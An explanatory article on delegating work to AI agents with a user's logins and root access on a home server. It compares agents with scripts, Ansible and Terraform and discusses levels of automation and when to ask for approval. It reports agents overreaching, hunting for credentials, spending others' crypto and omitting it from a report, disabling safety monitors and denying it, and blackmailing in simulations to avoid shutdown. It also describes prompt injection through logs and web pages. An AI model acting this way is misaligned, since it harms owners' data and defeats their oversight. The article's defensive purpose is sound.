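# How much autonomy to give AI agents that use a person's logins and home servers

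## What an agent can do with a user's logins and administrator rights

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out in a loop until it judges the task done. Agents now work in people's browsers, on their computers, and on the servers and network equipment that some people run at home, which hobbyists call a homelab. An agent usually acts with its user's access, so it can send mail from the user's account or delete the user's files. It doesn't need a stolen password because the user has already logged in. How much an agent should do without a person's approval depends partly on what that access allows and how agents go wrong.

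For example, the owner of a home server might ask an agent for help because the disk is nearly full. The server holds the family's photos and a few services, which are programs that run all the time and that the household uses over the network. She asks the agent to free some disk space, update the album program that displays the photos, and use the router's web page to change the address of the DNS server, which translates website names into network addresses. She gives the agent a root shell on the server, which is a command line with permission to change or delete anything, and a browser in which she has already logged in to the router. These are routine jobs that a person who knew the machine might finish in half an hour.

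### The agent loop

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, documents the loop that its coding agent, Claude Code, runs in. The model receives the user's request along with background instructions, a list of available tools and the conversation so far. It replies with text, a tool call, or both. A tool call is a request for one action, such as running a command, opening a page or changing a file. The model only produces text, so the software around it, called the harness, carries out the action and returns the output to the model. The model then reads the output and replies again, and the loop ends when a reply contains no tool call.

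On the home server, the agent's first call would probably be the command that shows how full each disk is, and the next would list the largest folders. Later calls would depend on what that listing showed. A complex task can take dozens of calls, and the owner writes none of them. In an ordinary session, according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop stops when the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. "Free some space" has no natural end point, so the model, not the owner, decides how much is enough.

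A person can step in through the harness. It can run a call immediately, wait for the user's approval, or refuse the call under a standing rule. It can also let a second model decide, which became the default for individual subscribers in August 2026, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced. The user can interrupt at any moment, and whoever sets up the agent can cap the number of turns or the money it spends. If the harness refuses a call, it returns the refusal to the model as the call's result and the loop continues. The model typically then tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Some models are more persistent than others. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model in internal use that often kept looking for a way around restrictions where its predecessors had stopped and gone back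 to the user.

An agent can also lose its owner's instructions during a long session. The model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, so when a conversation nears that limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. The summary may omit early instructions, such as "leave the photo folder alone." Anthropic's remedy is to put lasting rules in a file that the harness includes with every request, though this doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them.

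### A browser that has already logged in

After a user logs in, the website gives the browser a cookie, a short string of characters that the browser sends back with each later request. The site treats any request with that cookie as coming from the user, and this session may last for weeks. When an agent uses the same browser, its requests include the same cookie, so the site cannot readily tell them from the user's. Strong passwords and codes sent to the user's phone give no protection during the session, because the user has already entered them. The agent faces another check only if the site asks for a password or code again before a sensitive step.

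Products differ in how much of this power they give the agent. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined seven browsers with built-in agents in January and February 2026. The most restrictive gave the model only limited information about a page, in a fixed format. In most of the least restrictive, the agent appeared to operate the browser as a human user would. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also point out that some agents can read what a user types into masked fields, such as passwords.

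Roesner and Kohlbrenner's main concern is the same-origin policy, which browsers have enforced for decades. It keeps one website from reading or changing another's pages and cookies, so a malicious page in one tab cannot read the bank account page open in another. The policy does not restrict an agent that can read several sites and type into all of them, so the agent can carry text from one site to another as a person could. They conclude that the barrier between sites is then only as strong as the agent's ability to resist being steered by a malicious page.

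When the owner asks an agent to change a router setting, the choice of browser matters as much as the wording of the request. The agent only needs to change one field on one page, but if she lets it use her everyday browser, it may also be able to reach her email, her shopping accounts and any other site where she is logged in. Other accounts commonly send their password resets to email.

### A root shell or an administrator's key

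On the command line, Claude Code can run any command that its user could run, according to Anthropic's guide to the program. If the user is root, that includes almost every command. An administrator's key, a long secret that programs use in place of a login, gives an agent the same kind of access to a remote service, because the server accepts any request that carries the key, whoever wrote it.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), represents a computer-use agent as a policy π(a_t | h_t, o_t, g, c). At step t, the model picks an action a_t based on its internal state h_t, its current observation o_t, the user's goal g and a set of constraints c. The observation is partial, so a folder listing may show sizes and dates but not that one folder holds the only copy of the photos from a child's first year. The expression has no term for permissions. The model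 chooses the action, but the system determines what that action can do, so a command that would fail under an ordinary account may empty a disk when run as root.

A single click by an agent can confirm a factory reset, but the effect of a click is hard to tell from a record of screen coordinates. A shell command can do more in a single step, and a mistake in one does more damage. Chen and colleagues consider commands often easier to audit, however, because each leaves a line of text that a person can inspect. They also warn that a window may change between the moment the agent looks at it and the moment it clicks.

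An agent can make changes that its undo feature cannot reverse. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it, so that the user can restore the earlier version. Those snapshots cover only file changes, and Anthropic notes that they cannot reverse actions on remote systems such as databases. A router is also a remote system, and a wrong DNS address on it can cut the household off from most of the internet. If the model runs in a provider's data centre, as large models do, the agent may lose its own connection too, and the owner then has to repair the setting by hand.

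### Four causes of harm

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a form of automated review whose threat model lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: overeager behavior, an honest mistake, prompt injection and a misaligned model. This is the company's working classification, and the post does not measure how common each cause is.

Overeager behavior, or overreach, means that the agent understands the goal and tries to help, but does more than the user would approve. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes several cases. One user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel lines of work in a code project), and the agent moved to delete branches on the shared server too, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Another agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. In a later case, from Anthropic's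 August announcement, the request was for read-only access to billing data, but the agent sought a role with full administrative control. On the home server, an overeager agent might delete old phone backups because they are large and nobody has opened them for years.

An agent may find access for itself, which is a particular concern on a machine full of stored keys. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes a research model that needed test currency, which has no real value, for a task. When the model could not get any the normal way, it searched for funded wallets that it could open with publicly known recovery phrases. It considered whether using one was acceptable, decided that the funds were in effect abandoned, and spent them. OpenAI commented that the model had relied on its own estimate of the harm when it needed the wallet owner's consent.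 The model also left the source of the funds out of its final report.

An honest mistake starts from a false belief about what an action affects. Anthropic's post describes a user who wrote "cancel my job" and an agent that tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. In an incident that OpenAI judged low in severity, an agent whose commands had all begun to hang issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill. Only a timeout prevented it. From an ordinary account, such a command can kill a limited set of processes, but as root it can kill nearly everything running on the machine.

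The errands on the home server can combine to cause this kind of mistake. Many home servers run each service in a container, a sealed package whose lasting data is kept in a separate store called a volume. Suppose the agent removes the album program's container to install the new version, then tries to free space on the full disk before creating the replacement. Docker, the usual container software, treats a volume as unused when no container refers to it. The agent runs Docker's command to delete all unused volumes, which seems sensible from what it can see, and destroys the albums and captions, along with the photos themselves if the owner stored them there. Because both steps are standard maintenance, a person who approved each one separately could easily miss the connection.

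In prompt injection, someone plants an instruction in a web page, file or message, and the agent wrongly treats it as part of its orders. An agent updating a service will read release notes on the web, and one looking for the cause of a full disk will read log files, which may contain text that strangers sent to the server. The success rate of these attacks varies greatly with the model and its safeguards.

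The remaining case is a misaligned model, in the strict sense of one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in the same post that it did not currently see this in practice. The remark dates from the spring of 2026. Anthropic launched auto mode on March 24, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic unchains Claude Code with auto mode* (2026). The company had said something similar about real deployments a year earlier, when it published simulations in which models acted against the people they worked for, in some scenarios by blackmailing a user to avoid a shutdown.

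Later reports give some reason to doubt the remark. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In the worst case a model published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. Anthropic found that the models had acted recklessly and tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue working, but it found no goals beyond the assigned task. It considered such conduct unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. This is a developer's account of its own models, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently. In October Britain's AI Security Institute similarly found reasoning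 biased towards continuing the assigned task, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, including 25 that involved some deception as well as overreach. METR chose many of these cases because they were interesting and took others from public reports, so the list cannot show how often such incidents occur. No agent in the 44 cases had taken effective steps to disable a monitor. In October, however, OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had disabled or weakened monitoring tools and that one had then denied it. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* reports that the company could not yet say whether the models had followed instructions too zealously or had a tendency to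 evade monitoring.

Anthropic's remark therefore holds only if misalignment means a model pursuing a goal of its own. These reports do not establish a case of that, and OpenAI's question remains open. Anthropic has since documented misalignment against real systems if the term also covers recklessness in carrying out a user's task. The owner of a home server has more reason to worry about overreach and honest mistakes, since everyday work has produced clear examples of both. The signs of concealment still matter to the owner, because they make an agent's closing summary less reliable than the record of what it ran.

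### How a home differs from a company

Much of the published experience with agents comes from companies, where different people often request, make and check a change. Anthropic describes customers such as Adobe and Nuro, where teams let agents work unattended and receive finished pull requests, which are proposed code changes that wait until an engineer accepts them. Another customer set the permission mode centrally for 550 employees. At home, one person writes the request, grants the access, answers the prompts and judges the result, so no colleague will notice if she has misunderstood her own server.

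Companies can also try a change on a test copy first, but few homes have a second server, so the agent makes the change directly on the real one. Backups are often missing, or nobody has ever tried to restore from them, although it is hard to say how often. A backup on the same machine offers little protection, because an agent with root access can delete it along with the original. An agent asked to free space may even delete the backup first, since it looks for large, untouched files and old backups are often both. For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems on which real work depends, Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves. A home server with the only copy of a family's photos arguably counts as production infrastructure too.

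A home server has some advantages over a company's. No customers depend on it, the owner can unplug it in person, and a failed update may take no more than an evening to fix. She can usually restore a router setting if she noted the old value. She can often return to the previous version of the album program if its data is intact, though some updates convert the data to a format that the old version cannot read. Deleted photos without a backup are lost permanently, and they belong to relatives who never agreed to give an agent access to them.

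## How a supervised agent differs from scripts and automation tools

The owner of the home server could clear old files and update the album program without an agent. People have automated such work for decades using programs with no language model, and those programs can also run as root and delete anything. But a person writes such a program's instructions before it runs, while an agent chooses its commands as it runs.

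The simplest of these programs is a shell script, a text file of commands that the computer carries out in order. On Linux, a scheduler called cron can start a script at set times. Vixie's *crontab(5)* (2012), the manual page for cron's schedule files, explains an entry as "run this command at this time on this date". The command runs with the permissions of the schedule's owner, so whatever root schedules runs as root. Ansible, a tool for configuring servers, follows a playbook, a file of tasks to perform on one or more machines. HashiCorp's Terraform manages infrastructure such as virtual machines by comparing a configuration file with what exists, producing a plan of changes and applying it. Home Assistant, which controls household devices, runs automations. Each has a trigger, a list of actions and optional conditions that must be met before the actions run.

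A program is deterministic if the same starting conditions always lead to the same actions. For example, a script that deletes files more than 30 days old will pick the same files whenever the folder's contents and the date are the same. An operation is idempotent if running it twice leaves the same result as running it once. Setting the router's DNS address is idempotent, but adding a line to the end of a file is not. A declared state describes the desired result, such as "the album program is installed and running", and the tool works out the steps to reach it. None of these properties makes an operation safe, since even deleting the photo folder is idempotent.

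### What a person can read before the run

With cron, the owner decides what will run when she saves the schedule, and anyone who can open the files can read the exact commands. Ansible's documentation recommends writing a playbook for any task that will be run more than once and keeping it under source control, which records every change to a file, so she can see what has changed since she last read it. Home Assistant users also write their automations in advance, in a visual editor or as text.

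With Terraform, the owner writes the configuration in advance, but Terraform works out the changes shortly before the run and normally prompts her to approve them. She can also save the plan to a file, inspect it and pass it to the apply command. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, Terraform then runs without a further prompt because passing the file counts as approval. It makes only the changes listed in the plan.

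Before an agent runs, only the request and any standing instructions exist. The owner can ask for a plan, but the plan is just text from the model, and the ordinary agent loop doesn't check later tool calls against it. If a command fails, the agent may depart from the plan without anyone noticing. Approving an agent's plan therefore gives the owner much less assurance about what will run than approving a saved Terraform plan.

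### Running the same job twice

Most Ansible modules, the units of code that carry out tasks, first check whether the machine is already in the desired state and do nothing if it is, though Ansible's documentation warns that some don't. Similarly, Terraform reports that there is nothing to do if the configuration and the system already match, according to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*. Even a fixed playbook can produce different results over time. One sample playbook in Ansible's documentation specifies the latest version of a web server, and Ansible's checking tool flags that line because the latest version may be different next month.

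Cron runs a command at each scheduled time, so it can run a job twice when the clocks go back and miss one when they go forward. Running a clean-up twice does no harm, but a script that appends to a file will leave a duplicate. If a trigger fires while a Home Assistant automation is still running, Home Assistant by default logs a warning and doesn't start a second run.

An agent's second run is harder to predict than a script's. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software usually picks one at random, favoring the more probable ones. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a tutorial on this variability, points out that a difference that would be harmless in a chat reply may become a different tool call, code edit or decision to stop. Each result feeds into the next choice, so a small early difference can grow. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent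 Consistency* (2026) reports that agents given the same task may call entirely different tools or give users contradictory information.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) measured how much an agent's actions vary when it repeats the same task. Mehta ran agents built on four models ten times each on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a test that usually requires combining facts from several articles. On average, ten identical runs produced between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model. With one model, Llama, the runs diverged at the second step on about half the tasks. Agents were also less accurate when their runs varied more. They were right 82–87% of the time when the ten runs followed at most two sequences, but 41–65% of the time when the runs followed four or more. The gap remained after Mehta controlled for question difficulty.

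These were research questions, not server maintenance, and two different sequences can reach the same answer. The figures also mean that many runs repeated an earlier one, but the owner can't know in advance whether the next run will. Mehta improved accuracy by accepting an answer only when three runs agreed, although this left about four in ten questions unanswered. An owner could similarly ask three times for a list of files to delete and distrust the list if it keeps changing. She can't check the deletion itself this way, because the first run changes the disk.

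She can therefore review a script once and reuse it for as long as the script and its surroundings stay the same. With an agent, her approval covers only the actions she saw. If the agent cleaned the disk sensibly in March, that is some evidence that it will do so again in June, but she hasn't approved the commands it will choose then. Repeating a task can also cause harm even when each run looks reasonable. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites duplicate emails and conflicting calendar entries as examples.

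### What a dry run shows

A dry run reports what a program would do without doing it. Terraform's plan is probably the most useful dry run, since it lists the proposed changes and the owner can apply exactly that list. A plan may go out of date if someone changes the system in the meantime, so HashiCorp tells users to recheck the final plan before applying it.

Ansible's dry run, called check mode, has larger gaps. Ansible's *Validating tasks* calls it "just a simulation". Modules that don't support it do nothing and report nothing, and tasks that depend on an earlier task's result produce no output. TechTarget's *Try out an Ansible dry run in under 5 minutes* notes that Ansible skips the modules for running shell commands. If the owner's playbook deletes files with a shell command, the dry run may therefore look harmless even though the real run will delete them. A playbook can also set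 a task to make real changes even in check mode, so it's worth searching someone else's playbook for that setting.

Cron can check the syntax of a schedule but can't do a dry run of the command, so the script's author has to provide one, such as a version that prints the names of the files it would delete. Home Assistant lets a user test a condition safely, but every method in its *Testing automations* for testing an action actually carries out the action. Simulating a trigger starts every automation that reacts to it, including any the user has forgotten. Afterwards, the user can review a step-by-step trace of each automation's last five runs.

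Some tools built for agents can preview a single action. For example, pmox, which lets an agent manage home servers that run the Proxmox software, can show the exact request it would send. But the preview can't show what the agent will do after reading the reply.

### When something unexpected happens

Fixed instructions handle only the cases their author foresaw. A shell script normally continues after a command fails, unless its author has set it to stop. Suppose a script enters a folder of old exports and then deletes everything in the current folder. If someone has renamed the export folder, the first command fails and the second deletes the contents of whatever folder the script started in. By default, Ansible stops work on the machine where a task failed but continues on the others.

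Home Assistant automations often break because the home has changed. Home Assistant's *Troubleshooting automations* describes automations that stop working because the owner renamed a sensor, replaced a broken device or installed an update. A restart also cancels any automation in the middle of a delay. An agent could look up the sensor's new name and carry on. This ability to adapt is the best reason to use an agent, but it also makes agents hard to predict. In one incident described earlier, an agent responded to a login error by searching for other credentials.

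Ordinary automation also destroys data, and does so quickly and exactly as written. The standard Linux command for finding and deleting old files will delete everything in a folder if the script's author puts the delete option before the age test. Docker's command for removing unused volumes, which destroyed the albums in the earlier example, would do the same if a weekly schedule ran it halfway through an update. Terraform's option to skip approval also skips it for deletions. An Ansible task runs on every machine that matches a pattern, so if the pattern is too broad, a mistake in the task affects machines it was never meant for.

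Reading the instructions beforehand doesn't always catch such errors. A cron entry for 4:30 on the 1st and the 15th that also names Friday runs the command on the 1st, the 15th and every Friday, though it looks as if it would run only when one of those dates falls on a Friday. Similarly, a Home Assistant automation that waits up to a set time for a backup to finish will by default continue when the time runs out, even if the backup is still running.

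Predictability alone doesn't make fixed automation safe. The tools' documentation gives no loss rates, so we can't tell from it whether scripts or agents destroy more data for the same amount of work. But a fault in a script stays in the file, where the owner can find it, and her correction applies to every later run. If an agent makes a bad choice, adding an instruction against it only makes a repeat less likely, and the next mistake may be different.

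### Cleaning the disk in three ways

Suppose the owner knows that the album program leaves old exports in one folder. She could write this script:

`find /srv/album/exports -type f -mtime +30 -delete`

The script deletes files in that folder whose contents haven't changed for more than 30 days. She first runs it with `-print` in place of `-delete` and reads the list of files. If the list looks right, she puts `-delete` back and has cron run the script every Sunday night. Her review remains valid as long as the folder contains only exports she can spare. The script won't help if the disk is full because a log file somewhere else has grown to 200 gigabytes.

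She could instead ask an agent to free some space whenever the disk fills up. In March it might delete the exports and some cached installation files. In June, given the same request, it might delete the huge log file, as she would want, or the old phone backups, which she would never agree to delete. To supervise it properly, she has to read the commands each time and understand what each one affects.

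The third way uses the agent only to investigate and write a script. Working from an account that can read the disk but can't delete anything, the agent finds the exports and the log file, then writes a script that removes old exports and limits the log's size. The owner reads the script, runs a version that only prints what it would change, and schedules the real one with cron. No model takes part in the weekly runs. If a stranger plants an instruction in the log file, the script won't act on it, as long as it never runs text from the log as a command.

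This arrangement still depends on how well she reads the script. A misplaced option is easy to miss in a long script of terse shell commands, so a short script that does one job is safer. The agent must also be unable to change the script after she approves it. By default, cron requires that only the owner can write to a schedule file, but the script it starts is a separate file and needs the same protection. She should also reread the script when the server changes, for example if a relative starts keeping finished albums in the export folder.

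### LEASH

Some jobs are harder to script because they involve a website that keeps changing or a judgment about what a page shows. *Agents on a LEASH* (Michelson, Bibal and Minton, 2026) proposes a compromise for web agents, a framework called LEASH in which a person writes the sequence of steps in advance, including any conditions and loops, and a model carries out each step. Every step consists of a check, one action and another check. To enter a username, for instance, the agent confirms that the page has a username field, types the name, then reads the field back to check that it holds the right value. If either check fails, the agent records the error and stops until the next run.

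A supervised agent uses a model for each step so that it can keep working when the site changes. A conventional script may look for a form field by its internal name and fail when the site's designers rename it, while a model can usually still recognise the field. However, the model occasionally misses a login button that a script would have found.

Michelson and colleagues tested LEASH on the live website of the *Journal of AI Research*, where staff check by hand whether each new submission meets basic requirements. The agent logged in and checked that the paper was a PDF in the journal's format, that the list of authors matched the website's, and that the authors had answered three required questions. It wrote its verdict and reasons in a spreadsheet, and a person made the final decision. In about two weeks in the autumn of 2025 it gave 91 verdicts, of which 9 were wrong. It was wrong about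 1 of the 33 papers it passed as ready for review and none of the 19 it rejected for not being PDFs. It did worst on the required questions, with 3 errors in 16. The prompt's instructions were to check only that answers existed, but the agent sometimes judged their quality.

The researchers also compared LEASH with Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, which received the whole job in one prompt. They were unwilling to run Comet on the real site with a privileged login, so they built a local copy with five sample papers and ran each system three times. LEASH was right about every paper in all three runs. Comet got everything right in one run and scored 60% in another. It never finished the remaining run, in which it got stuck trying to open a PDF, made up six web addresses, and tried to call one of the site's programming interfaces. This did no damage on the copy, but with the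 same access to the live site, Comet might have deleted or rejected a paper.

The comparison is small and comes from the company that built LEASH. Michelson and colleagues call it an illustration, not a general benchmark, and say they couldn't measure how much safer the checks made the agent. The two systems differed in more than the checks, and newer models have since overtaken both. The live trial was also safe partly because its steps never included rejecting a paper. The 9 errors reached a spreadsheet, where a person could catch them.

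The same method would work for the router. The owner could require the agent to open the settings page, confirm that the DNS field holds the old address, type the new one, read it back, save it, and confirm that the router has kept it. She could review those steps once, but she would still be relying on the model to recognise the right field, so the checks matter most just before the save. In future work, Michelson and colleagues would like the agent to write code that operates the browser, because people can test code automatically. That would make web agents more like the agent-written script.

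### Which jobs suit which tool

A scheduled script suits a small recurring job whose steps the owner can state exactly, such as deleting old exports. Ansible is better for keeping a server in a known condition, especially if she may have to rebuild it after a disk fails. Terraform is better for creating and removing virtual machines when she wants to see the list of changes first. Home Assistant responds to events in the house. Even pmox, a tool designed for agents, directs users to Terraform or Ansible when they want declared state.

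An agent is worth using when nobody yet knows the steps. It can find out why a disk keeps filling up or why the album program won't start after an update, and much of that work requires only read access. Once it has found the cause, the owner can often turn the repair into a script or playbook that she reads before it runs. If she'll need the repair only once, a script may not be worth writing, and then she has to review the agent's commands instead. She might change the DNS address once every few years, and typing it in herself takes about a minute.

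## Theories of how much to delegate and when to ask

The owner can easily keep the router job for herself. Clearing the disk is harder to divide, because she wants help finding what to delete but doesn't want to lose anything she values. Engineers were working out how to share such jobs between people and computers long before language models existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and set out ten levels of automation.

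### Ten levels and four functions

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000). The table paraphrases their version and applies each level to deleting old phone backups from the home server.

| Level | What the computer does | Deleting the phone backups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The owner finds the backups and deletes them herself |
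| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The agent lists every folder she could delete |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists the three that would free the most space |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It suggests the phone backups, and she types the command |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | It deletes them after she clicks "allow" |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | It deletes them in ten minutes unless she stops it |
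| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It deletes them and tells her |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | It deletes them and tells her if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | It deletes them and may or may not mention it |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It deletes them whatever she says |

An approval prompt puts the deletion at level 5. If the agent runs without prompts and finishes with a summary, the owner has chosen level 7, but she gets it only if the summary is complete. The research model that left the source of its test currency out of its final report was in effect working at level 9. Level 6 gives the owner a veto, but if the agent acts at three in the morning while she is asleep, she can't use it, and level 6 becomes the same as level 7.

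A single number doesn't show which part of the job the computer does. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided a task into four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. The agent could measure every folder and work out which backups are old on its own. The owner could then decide which ones to delete, and the agent could delete them. Her decision would still depend on the agent's analysis. If it wrongly reported that a newer copy of each backup existed, she might approve a deletion she would have refused had she looked for herself.

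### Levels defined by the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. As an operator, the owner plans the clean-up and the agent helps when she asks. As a collaborator, she shares the work with the agent and can edit its plan or take over at any point. As a consultant, she answers questions about which backups matter while the agent plans and does the work. As an approver, she hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs a password or needs her consent for an action such as the deletion. As an observer, she can only read the log and switch the agent off.

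These roles don't match the older levels one to one. An agent whose user is an approver might list folders at level 7 and delete backups at level 5 in the same job. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) matches its own five levels to ranges on Sheridan and Verplank's scale and allows the same agent a different level for each task. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts the five roles and calls for stricter governance as the user becomes less involved.

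Feng and colleagues' main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from an agent's capability. A very capable agent can still consult its user before every step. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, by which they mean an agent's capacity to act, including the tools it has. An agent that has a root shell but asks before every command has a great deal of agency and low autonomy. One that cleans the album export folder unattended, and can reach nothing else, has high autonomy and little agency. The second arrangement may well be safer, because a careless click on "allow" can't damage anything outside that folder.

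They also propose measuring autonomy by running the agent alone, then adding human involvement until it reaches a chosen success rate. This measures how much help an agent needs to finish, which may be less than its user wants to give. An agent that freed the disk by deleting the phone backups would pass without human involvement, unless the tester had thought to count the deletion as a failure.

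### What happens to a person who only watches

At the higher levels, the owner's job is mainly to notice trouble and step in. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which covers industrial process plants with some examples from aircraft, explains why people are poorly placed to do this. If designers see the operator as unreliable, they automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they can't. The operator often still has to deal with breakdowns, but no longer gets practice from doing the easier work.

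Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. An operator usually takes over because something has gone wrong, and so needs more skill than usual and knowledge of the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information.

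Watching is also difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Automatic alarms can take over the watching, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a computer makes decisions faster and from more information than a person could use, nobody can check those decisions as they happen. A person can only judge whether they look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task" when the computer is used because human judgement wasn't good enough.

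Owners of home servers can lose skill in the same way. An owner who set up the album program by hand once knew which volume held the captions. After a year of updates by an agent, she may have forgotten when the agent asks her about a volume whose name is a long string of random characters. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations wouldn't have. Someone who has an agent build the server from the start likewise hasn't learned to run it by hand.

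Speed is less of a problem at home, because an agent can wait at a prompt while the owner looks something up and nothing will crash, although stopping halfway through an update may leave the album program unavailable. Bainbridge regarded automatic shutdown as the straightforward answer wherever it is simple and inexpensive, and pausing an agent usually is. She also suggested that operators keep up their skills by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Similarly, the owner could do every fourth update herself. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) proposes intermediate levels of automation, so that operators stay involved and aware of what the system is doing.

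Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user wants the job finished but also has to check it, and repeated prompts wear down the attention that checking needs. They add that developers may treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favor agents that write confident summaries and leave out awkward details. This feedback loop is a hypothesis. Much of their evidence on lost skill comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and from programmers' own reports, so it makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how quickly people get worse at supervising agents.

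They consider the objection that people will adapt, as happened with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize while the job is running. The distinction is fair, though weaker for an agent that can only read.

### When a prompt is worth its cost

The owner's attention is limited, so she needs a way to decide which actions should wait for her approval. One way is to calculate the expected loss if the agent never asks. This is p × L, where p is the chance that an action is unwanted and L is the loss that remains after she has recovered what she can.

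Now suppose it asks. Let q be the chance that she refuses the action, given that it is unwanted, and c the cost of interrupting her. An unwanted action now gets through only when she fails to refuse it, so the expected cost is p × (1 − q) × L + c. Subtracting this from p × L gives the net benefit of the prompt, p × q × L − c. The prompt is worth its cost when

p × q × L > c

with L and c in the same unit, here the owner's time.

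To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose that 1 action in 500 is unwanted (p = 0.002), she refuses 60% of the unwanted ones (q = 0.6), and each prompt takes her 15 seconds (c = 15).

| Action | Loss after recovery | p × q × L | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete installation files that she can download again | 2 minutes | 0.14 seconds | No |
| Delete the volume with the albums and captions, with no backup | 40 hours of rebuilding | 173 seconds | Yes |
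| Delete the same volume, with a tested backup | 1 hour of restoring | 4.3 seconds | No |

With these values of p, q and c, a prompt is worthwhile once the loss exceeds about three and a half hours. The backup changes whether the agent should ask, even though the agent is no more reliable and the owner no more attentive. But the backup has to be tested. If there is a 10% chance that it won't restore and she has to rebuild everything, the average loss rises to 4.9 hours and the prompt is worth 21 seconds, so the agent should ask.

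The rule assumes that the owner never refuses an action she would have wanted, and that a refusal prevents the whole loss. An interruption can also waste far more than 15 seconds. If the agent stops at its first question at midnight and the owner answers at breakfast, the agent loses a night of working time, though the delay may not matter if the task is to free space on a disk that won't fill up until next week.

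*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks after taking an irreversible action notifies the person but gives them no control. In the rule's terms, q is then zero because a refusal can't prevent anything. The paper also suggests that human involvement is often most valuable at decision boundaries and when something looks abnormal, but finds that the evidence doesn't settle where the threshold should be.

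### Where the rule can mislead

The calculation treats q, the owner's chance of refusing an unwanted action, as fixed, but it may fall as prompts multiply. Suppose the agent asks about 40 trivial actions and q drops from 0.6 to 0.2. Answering those prompts takes ten minutes and makes every later prompt less useful. The value of a prompt before a five-hour loss falls from 22 seconds to 7, so it is no longer worth asking. The value of a prompt before the forty-hour loss falls from 173 seconds to 58, which is still enough to justify asking. The agent should therefore count the harm a trivial question does to later, serious ones, and the threshold for asking should be higher than c alone suggests. Experiments are needed to measure how far q falls.

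Mitchell and colleagues (2026) recommend batch review, in which an agent completes a unit of work and then shows the user all the changes together. For deletions, the agent has to show the list before it acts. Ten deletions that each risk a one-hour loss don't justify ten prompts, since each prompt is worth only 4.3 seconds. One prompt listing all ten is worth 43 seconds, so it is worthwhile if she can read the list in half a minute as carefully as she would read separate prompts. A combined list could also help her catch the earlier mistake with the album program's volume, which the rule would miss if she applied it to each command separately.

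The agent also has to know which actions are serious, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem. An agent that believes a volume is unused will expect little loss from deleting it and won't ask. The owner is safer setting a standing rule for each type of action, such as requiring her approval before the agent deletes any volume, whatever it thinks the volume contains.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve every action in long tasks, and that approval requirements can relax once an agent has shown that it is reliable. But it takes a long record to show that failures are rare. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, an owner needs to see about 1,500 actions in a row with no unwanted ones before she can be 95% confident that the chance of an unwanted action is below 0.002. The actions must also be similar, and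 a new version of the model may behave differently. A few months of clean-ups without problems on one home server wouldn't provide that much evidence about deletions.

Prompt injection also breaks the calculation, because an attacker will pick the most damaging action available, which makes the average loss from past actions a poor guide to the next loss. The attacker will also prefer actions that don't require approval. If the owner exempts web requests because hundreds of them have been harmless, a web request becomes the best way to send her router password to a stranger. For an agent that reads untrusted text, she should consider the worst thing it could do without asking. She can reduce that loss with a sandbox or a scoped credential, which the server limits to certain actions. Both work even if she doesn't notice the attack.

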